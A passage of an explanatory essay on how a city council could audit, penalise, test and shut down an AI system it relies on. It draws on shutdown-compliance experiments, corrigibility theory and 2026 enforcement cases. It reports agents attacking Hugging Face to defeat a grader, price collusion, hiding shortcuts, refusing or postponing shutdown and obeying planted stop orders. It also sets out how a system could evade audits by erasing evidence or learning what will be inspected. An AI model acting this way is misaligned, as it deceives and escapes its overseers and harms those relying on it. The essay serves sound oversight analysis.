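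Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a breach survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn beforehand what the auditor will examine, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

Penalties don't deter a system that can destroy the evidence against it. If erasing all trace of a breach reduced the council's system's payoff by 6, the breach would still leave it with a net gain of 4, whatever the inspection rate or penalty. Moving the log to where the system can't edit it would deter breaches more than multiplying F by a thousand.

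Harsh penalties also don't deter a system that can find out what the auditor will examine. Suppose finding out whether the auditor will inspect its next action lowers the system's payoff by 3. If the system then commits a breach only when no inspection is coming, its average payoff is 10(1 − q) − 3, where q is the probability of inspection. This is positive unless the council inspects at least 70 per cent of actions, however large the penalty F is. Rare inspections with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to such spying. Zhu and colleagues recommend auditing after the action where possible, because the choice of what to audit then can't leak before the system acts.

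The council could also plant honeytokens, which are false records that set off an alarm when anyone uses them. One could be an invented household in the municipal housing register. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which Gans argues that the mere possibility of such traps could make AI agents more cautious. The paper's model calculates how much caution a given risk of detection produces, but it does not cover Gans's case, in which an agent is unsure whether any trap exists.

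### Credit for stopping

OpenAI's agents had little to lose when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Their task was to exploit particular weaknesses in a test system and submit the secret codes they found there. Many agents had already obtained the codes by unauthorised means. OpenAI's grader did not check how the codes were obtained, but according to Gans and Holden, the published description of the test led these agents to expect such a check, and they kept attacking other systems to defeat it.

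Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that cheated would earn credit if it succeeded. If caught, it expected to be disqualified and earn nothing, the same as if it had stopped. Cheating was therefore never worse than stopping, and agents that believed they were already disqualified had no reason to hold back. The evidence of the main violation did survive the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden attribute the failures to the size of the penalty and to a grader fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn how it worked.

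*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* considers telling agents that nobody will check how they obtained the codes, which would give them less reason to attack anyone else's systems. But the paper objects that this effectively tells them cheating will go undetected, and the exercise could no longer show whether they had cheated.

Giving the system credit for stopping is a better remedy. Suppose the council demands a margin of error that its system can achieve only by exceeding the budget, and meeting the demand is worth 10 to the system. If stopping earns nothing and the system only forfeits the 10 when caught, overspending is the better choice for it at any detection rate below 100 per cent. Adding a penalty of 90 lowers that threshold to 10 per cent. If the system also earns 4 for reporting that the task is impossible within its mandate, the threshold falls to 6 per cent, because overspending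 now means giving up that credit.

Too much credit for declining would teach the system to give up. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost everything. The council should therefore give the credit only after someone has confirmed that the task was impossible. For the survey, they can check this by multiplying the number of interviews needed by the price of each.

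Leniency for confessing a breach is harder to get right. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, study a company that discovers a problem by chance and can either report it or hide it. They find that the overseer should usually combine random audits with an offer to pay part of the repair cost if the company reports the problem. Reporting should never cost the company more than evading the audit would.

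This suits honest mistakes, such as the miscounted invoices, better than deliberate breaches. In the example with a hiding cost of 6 and an inspection rate of 20 per cent, a system that has already committed a breach will confess only if it loses no more than about 7 by doing so. But a system that expects to lose only 7 for a breach worth 10 has a reason to commit it. Gans and Holden suggest penalising the decision to continue after a breach, which can work if continuing without leaving evidence is costly enough.

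### What can count as a penalty

A fine has no effect on an AI system that owns nothing. The nearest equivalent during training is a low score, which leads the training process to adjust the model's weights so that the penalised behaviour becomes less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense, which doesn't require the model to think about rewards.

Training can penalise only the breaches that somebody detects, so it may teach a model to hide them. This happened when OpenAI penalised models for mentioning shortcuts in their reasoning. The council also can't retrain the model, so its audit findings change the system's behaviour only if the supplier uses them in training.

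The council can reduce the system's autonomy as a penalty without involving the supplier. After a breach, it can require approval for steps that the system used to take alone. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a similar arrangement, in which an agent chooses whether to act or ask while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Closer supervision can stop some breaches whether or not the system minds it. But the prospect of supervision deters a system only if the system values acting alone, for example because waiting for approval makes the task harder to finish.

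Similarly, a system that wanted to influence the city's transport policy for years would lose a great deal if the council replaced it, while one that cared only about this month's report would lose nothing once the report was in.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes some researchers' proposals to offer a model money or computing power in return for working in good faith or admitting that it has misbehaved. If the model valued what it was offered, losing it could serve as a penalty. The article also notes that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are, if at all.

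### Systems without stable goals

That disagreement leads to a serious objection:

1. Deterrence works only on a system that weighs a later loss against a present gain.
2. To do this, the system needs goals that last from the breach until the penalty.
3. Present AI systems have no such goals.
4. So penalties don't deter them.

The third premise is too strong for penalties that fall within a single task. OpenAI's agents changed what they did because they expected a check. In another experiment, reported by Harvard (2026), researchers asked AI agents to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise its profits. Nobody told the agents to break rules or forbade them to. The agents withheld refunds and colluded on prices, and Eugene Soltes, who led the study, considers it unambiguous that they did so deliberately to make more money. Neither case shows an agent holding back because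 of a consequence that would come after its task ended. The objection may well be right about a penalty such as replacement next month.

A penalty can reduce breaches even if the model cannot anticipate it, because a low score in training changes how the model tends to behave. Penalties can also fall on the developer, which has lasting interests and can pay fines. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that decide in ways nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. Kolt favours rules that include liability for the people and companies behind these agents.

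The inspection condition then applies to the supplier. If the supplier saves 20,000 euros by skipping tests and the contract sets a penalty of 180,000 euros, the council needs a 10 per cent chance of detecting the omission. The penalty should depend on something the supplier can influence, since the supplier can't prevent some breaches, such as one caused by an official who gave the system the wrong password.

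*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning a harmful practice, so that the regulator has to detect it again. When the law limits the size of sanctions, the firm may comply, do harm until the regulator catches it, or keep redesigning. Better AI monitoring can end the constant redesigning, but only if the regulator invests enough. If it invests too little, it may find more violations and do more work without reducing total harm. The firm can raise the investment needed by using AI to make its redesigns cheaper.

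### How much people can review

A person usually has to confirm a breach before the council punishes anyone for it, so the inspection rate is limited by how much time people have to review cases. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review about thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of internal coding agents.

Suppose the council's official can review 40 tasks a month, which is 20 per cent of the system's current 200. If the system starts completing 2,000 tasks a month, the official can review only 2 per cent. If the official detects half of the breaches in the reviewed tasks, the chance of detecting any given breach is 1 per cent, and the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 90 to 990.

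AI auditors can read far more than people can, but people still have to check what they flag. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several AI auditors on records of agents' work that METR's reviewers had labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best of them caught nearly all cases of agents gaming their tests and about 80 per cent of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit, although they might have complied with a different prompt.

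At that false-alarm rate, 2,000 innocent tasks would produce 100 false alarms a month, and the official has time to review only 40. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude from theory that when human review is the bottleneck, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. AI auditing can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent about $400,000 on AI analysis.

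Hall and Thompson think these auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case. The council could still base a penalty on an estimate by making part of the supplier's fee depend on the estimated breach rate. People would then have to check random samples of alerts and unflagged tasks, but not every alert.

### Tests that look like real work

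Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider an overseer that can't penalise the system or restrict its choices, and can only test it before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned system that recognises tests will behave well in all of them and do as it likes once deployed. So the overseer makes the tests look exactly like the real task and erases the system's memory after each one.

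The system now never knows whether its next action is real. In the model, a misaligned system gains R if it takes the bad action once deployed, loses 1 if it takes the good action, and gets 0 if the overseer doesn't deploy it. Because every occasion looks the same, it has to take the good action with the same probability g each time. If the overseer deploys only systems that pass all N tests, the misaligned system's expected payoff is

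gᴺ[(1 − g)R − g].

This is highest when g = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)). With R = 1, the results are:

| Number of tests | Chance of good behaviour each time | Chance that the misaligned system passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 45.5% | 0.04% |

A system that shares the overseer's aims passes every time, so a few tests are enough to screen out most misaligned ones. The tests also restrain any misaligned system that gets through. If R is 9, such a system values deployment enough to behave well up to 90 per cent of the time to get it. An overseer who can tolerate occasional bad actions might prefer such a system to none.

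Chen and colleagues show that an overseer who can't commit to a deployment rule can still screen out misaligned systems but can't discipline them as fully. They also consider leaving the system's memory intact and keeping it uncertain about how many tests there will be. This works only if the overseer can commit, because the overseer must sometimes deploy a system after learning nothing useful about it, and would prefer to back out at that point.

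Convincing tests are hard to build. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still screen out misaligned systems that get only partial clues about whether a task is real. The tests are worthless if a system can always tell, and recent models have become much better at recognising tests. To run such tests, the council would need simulated residents who answer interviews like real ones, a bank account that appears to pay invoices, and a copy of the housing register that the system could misuse. One city could hardly justify the expense, but a supplier that serves hundreds of cities might.

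## Stopping the system and withdrawing its authority

When a breach is too serious for a penalty, the council has the right to end the mandate, but it may not be able to do so in practice. Enforcement is credible only when the overseer can stop the system, will stop it even when doing so has serious drawbacks, and can manage without it afterwards.

### The council after two years of reliance

Suppose the council has used its system for two years. A week before the vote on the transport plan, the official discovers that the system has been using the residents' forum, which it was forbidden to do.

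The council can probably stop the system. The bank will close the payment account if two named officials ask, the data providers can cancel the system's logins, and the supplier can switch off the model. None of these steps needs the system's cooperation. Someone must also cancel the surveys the system has already ordered and stop any other agents it has started, which requires an independent record of both.

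Whether the council will stop the system depends on the cost. Suppose that a polling firm would charge 24,000 euros for a replacement survey and take six weeks, and that postponing the vote would cost 100,000 euros in contractors' fees. Stopping the system would then cost 124,000 euros. If the council expects 30,000 euros' worth of harm from keeping the system until then, it will keep the system. If the council had been paying a polling firm 6,000 euros a year to be ready to deliver within a week, the vote could go ahead. Stopping the system would cost 24,000 euros, and the council would have good reason to do it.

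The council's willingness to act therefore depends largely on having a substitute, and it has let its own survey staff go. It could test whether it can manage without the system by switching it off for one month a year and producing the figure another way. This might reveal a login that nobody knows how to cancel, or a polling firm that can't deliver in a week as expected. If the council can't do without the system in a quiet month, it is unlikely to give it up in the week of a vote.

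### Stopping a more capable system

A pessimist would reply that, whatever people prepare, they can stop a system much more capable than its overseers only for as long as it lets them. Enforcement needs detection, means and will, and the system can weaken all three. It can hide what it does, gain access that nobody meant it to have, and persuade its overseers or make itself hard to replace.

The argument that people may lack the will to stop the system is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on bad intent. People have good reason to rely on a system that does its job well. Rost expects legislatures to keep giving new tasks to a system that outperforms them, each time by a proper vote, until they have given away much of their authority.

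The point about means is weaker, because having an ability doesn't give a system the opportunity to use it. A system that knows more law than any judge still can't sign a court order, and one that is skilled at statistics still can't sign for payments from the council's bank account. KQED reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. But the agents had got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, so an overseer can't assume that a capable system will stay within the access it was given. The objection works best for systems that need little access to do their jobs.

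Overseers can let the system's authority expire, act against the company that runs it, or try to build a system that accepts being stopped. The pessimist leaves out these options by also assuming that overseers must take action against the system and that the system will resist.

### Authority that expires

A council that is busy, divided or embarrassed may never decide to stop a system. If the mandate has an expiry date, the system's authority ends unless the council renews it. The council could grant the mandate for three months at a time and have the payment account and data logins expire on the same day. If only the written mandate expired, the system could still make payments and access data without authority.

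Rost's closest historical parallel is the Roman dictator. In an emergency, the Senate could give one person full authority for at most six months to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, this arrangement worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered politically if he had refused. Where such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and persist, as they did in many states in the twentieth century.

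Renewal can also become a formality. The council could guard against this by renewing the mandate only after an auditor has checked the previous period and the yearly drill has succeeded. The system should not write the report that councillors base their vote on.

A mandate with an expiry date can still grow each time the council renews it. Rost describes three ways this happens and suggests a remedy for each. Legislators may hand over more tasks because the system did the earlier ones well. The council might add school policy to its system's work, for example, and then the budget. The remedy is to make the limits hard to change, such as by requiring a two-thirds vote. In a crisis, the system may act beyond its mandate and get approval only afterwards, which is another reason to write an emergency clause in advance. Unclear boundaries can also let the mandate grow, so someone independent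 should rule on them.

A right to object is weaker than an expiry date. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on collective action belonged at national level. The European Commission had to review the proposal but was free to keep it. It withdrew the proposal, but gave a lack of support from national governments as the reason.

### Corrigibility

Much of the problem would go away if the system accepted being stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it. It tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, it repairs the measure or at least tells them. It also preserves their ability to correct it and any new systems it creates.

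To see how hard this is to specify, they studied a system with a single shutdown button. They wanted a measure of value for the system to maximise that would lead it to

- shut down when someone presses the button,
- make no attempt to prevent this,
- make no attempt to bring it about,
- create only helpers that also obey shutdown commands, and
- otherwise do its normal work.

Designers can reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the council's system gets a reward of 10 for finishing a survey. If it gets only 4 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep officials away from the button. If it gets 15, it has a reason to provoke them into pressing it, perhaps by doing harm. A shutdown reward close to 10 avoids both problems, but the right figure changes whenever the reward the system expects from continuing changes.

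A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Let N be the value of normal work and S the value of a proper shutdown. If the system has taken action *a*, it receives N when nobody presses the button and S + f(*a*) when somebody does, where

f(*a*) = E[N | not pressed, *a*] − E[S | pressed, *a*]

and E means the expected value. The system then expects the same total in either case, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal work merely to change the chance of a shutdown.

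Unfortunately, it also won't sacrifice anything to keep the shutdown procedure working. If the council's system writes a program to conduct interviews, and making that program obey shutdown commands would take an extra minute, the system won't spend the minute, because the adjustment f(*a*) fully compensates it for the less effective shutdown.

Soares and colleagues also found a stranger fault. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but building a device that presses the shutdown button on tails is worth 10. This is because the formula counts only the payoff the system expects if nobody presses the button, and with the device in place, the button goes unpressed only on heads. The system therefore has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news.

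Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would solve the problem, since the system would still gain by finding a form of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They would rather build a system with no incentive to deceive. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes a system that aims to be shut down, rather than one that is indifferent to shutdown. If it escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. Such a system might still manipulate people into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues had raised this danger, but the later paper considers it less serious than they did.

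Even "shut down" needs a definition. A system that runs the machinery on a building site might endanger people by stopping at once, but if it has to dismantle the site safely first, it could keep running for days. The council's system might have 300 interviews booked for next week when it is ordered to stop. The mandate should state which work stops immediately, which work a person takes over, and who tells the residents.

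These results concern systems that maximise a fixed measure of value, which today's language models may not do. The results explain why corrigibility is hard to specify, but only experiments can show whether current models stop when told to.

### Whether current models accept shutdown

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request partway through records of agents at work, then asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, six kinds of request, two programming benchmarks and a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

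The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the other, and 1.4 per cent in the real conversations. The rates differed much more between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any of the three settings, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, reached 11.7 per cent.

An earlier round of tests, with no signature to check, shows how much it matters that a model can tell who is asking. The researchers also hid stop requests in files that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the higher rate:

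| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Stopped by a planted request, no check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
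| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check, most of the models that readily obeyed genuine requests also obeyed planted ones. A resident could then halt the council's survey by typing an official-looking order into an answer box. The council should sign its stop orders and keep the signing key where the system can't use it.

A signed request to stop doesn't guarantee that the model will stop. In the real conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi was told that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must stop, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In 18.5 per cent of the failures in the real conversations, the model agreed to stop rather than resisting, but chose the option to postpone.

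The researchers had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation, to check whether the tested models might have recognised the tests. The real conversations with the shutdown request included scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use, while the benchmarks scored about 0.95 or more. So the results from real conversations are probably the better guide to how the models behave in ordinary use.

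The tests measure only what a model does once the request arrives, so they would record no resistance from a system that had persuaded its overseer never to send one. Biyani and colleagues also tested only whether models resist in order to finish a task they were given, and a model with aims of its own might resist more. The low rates of resistance are encouraging for the council, but it shouldn't rely on obedience alone. If a stop order failed 11.7 per cent of the time, and cancelling the system's logins failed 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail only about once in 850 attempts.

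### The Oversight Game

An overseer would need to stop a system less often if the system asked for help at the right moments. Overman and Bayati study this in *The Oversight Game*, where the agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee that step. If the agent acts alone, its action always goes ahead, because the model represents settings where forced intervention would be impractical or impossible.

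The main theorem states that if the agent gains by acting alone at some step instead of asking, the human does not lose by it. This requires two assumptions. The game must have a shared score, Φ, such that whenever one player alone changes its behaviour, that player's gain or loss equals the change in Φ, apart from a term that depends only on the other player's behaviour. The human must also get no separate benefit from being asked. If the agent switches from asking to acting alone, then

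agent's gain = ΔΦ

human's gain = ΔΦ + ΔU,

where ΔU is the change in the human's separate term. The agent switches only if ΔΦ is at least zero, and the second assumption makes ΔU at least zero, so the human's gain can't be negative.

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same rewards, but then the theorem is hardly surprising. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40. In one of their experiments a single safety violation carries a penalty of 50, so small differences in reward can make the guarantee very weak.

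That experiment does show how a weak overseer can be useful. An agent had learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in its way. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know the route, so it corrected the agent with random safe moves. After the two trained together, the agent asked for help near danger, acted alone elsewhere, and reached its goal without touching the lava.

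In a second experiment, with simulated assistants that could send emails or grant access to smart locks, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. A language model played the human, so the experiment can't show how a tired official would behave. In both experiments, the researchers had also defined in advance what was dangerous. The council could do that for payments, but not for a questionnaire that might sway opinion. The game can help in designing a cooperative system, but it can't enforce limits on an unwilling one, because the human can't overrule an agent that acts alone.

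### Enforcement in 2026

The main enforcement actions of 2026 concerned companies and their products. In the first, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

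The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the order nor the reasons for it, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

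The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos, then lifted the controls. Anthropic restored general access to Fable by 1 July and promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

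The episode shows that a government can get a model used by hundreds of millions of people switched off within hours, without understanding the model better than its developer does. But the government was not the models' principal, and it was acting against possible misuse by people, not a breach by the models. Anthropic also obeyed, and its other models stayed available, which made the withdrawal easier on customers. A European council whose system ran on Fable 5 would have lost it that evening for reasons unrelated to the system's mandate. The council needs a substitute system ready for that situation as much as for a breach.

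In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at keeping to its authorised scope and at reporting honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science (*'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Earlier that month, OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet, so the company could not count on each new model keeping to its limits better than the last.

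The decision meant holding back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was better at finishing demanding tasks without help, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up lazily when it meets obstacles. But no customer yet depended on the model, so withdrawing it was far easier than withdrawing one in daily use. OpenAI was also under pressure from Florida's attorney general, who had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The same report adds that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it withdrew only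 the release.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state claims that the company misled the public about safety and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

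IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking a fine of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the fine would total only $200,000 per defendant, so the orders and the profits matter much more. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported. An injunction could eventually change how OpenAI tests its models, but the suit was filed four months after an attack, too late to stop it.

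In all three cases, the enforcer relied on a company being able to control its own models. Acting against the operator gives a body with less expertise real power, because a company has property, staff and a legal address. But the company still has to stop the system itself. If it permanently lost control of the system, a court order against the company would achieve very little.

### Overseers who understand less

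Rost argues more generally that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. For example, citizens can't accept reasons they can't follow. Rost asks what would happen if a superintelligent system held limited public authority, even if it was trying to do its job. He assesses this case on six dimensions and considers what it would take to repair each failure.

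| Dimension | What it requires | What a repair would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | New political theory |
| Accountability | The system can explain itself and face consequences | Mainly technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Mainly technical progress, though Rost is less sure |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | New political theory |
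| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system fails | Better institutions |

Better institutions could enforce the limits of a mandate through independent review, and could avoid dependence on a single system by using several that check each other. Rost doesn't think such institutions could make a decision legitimate if no citizen could follow the reasoning behind it even with full access. If the reasoning were merely hidden, better tools for examining the system might be enough.

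The conclusion may seem built into the method, since Rost applies standards that require understanding to a system defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, so not everything fails them. That is a fair defence of the standards, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because none of those institutions is by definition beyond human understanding. How people already oversee experts is a better test of the claim.

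A legislature can oversee a central bank or a court without matching its understanding of the whole job. Few legislators could reproduce a central bank's forecasts, but legislators can compare inflation with the target, question the governor in public, and appoint someone else or change the bank's mandate. Most members of a parliament know less law than the judges of its highest court, but judges publish their reasons, other lawyers criticise them, and parliament can often change the law for future cases. In both cases, the legislature needs a limit it can check, advice from people who don't work for the expert, and the power to change the mandate or the person.

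Rost accepts that these arrangements work but attributes their success to a modest gap in ability. Legislators have staff economists who can tell them when the bank's claims are unsound. With a superintelligent system, they might have no advisers able to do this, and the system might also influence the measures by which people judged it, in which case checks that now fail separately would fail together. Other AI systems could replace the staff economists, but they might share the first system's faults.

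The examples therefore suggest that not every kind of enforcement requires parity. A parliament can dismiss a governor without knowing which forecast went wrong, and the council can stop its system for using a forbidden source without understanding its statistics. Rost's concern applies much more strongly to the clause requiring an unshaded estimate, because the council's only figure for public opinion comes from its system. Legislators judging a central bank can compare its results with inflation figures that someone else compiles.
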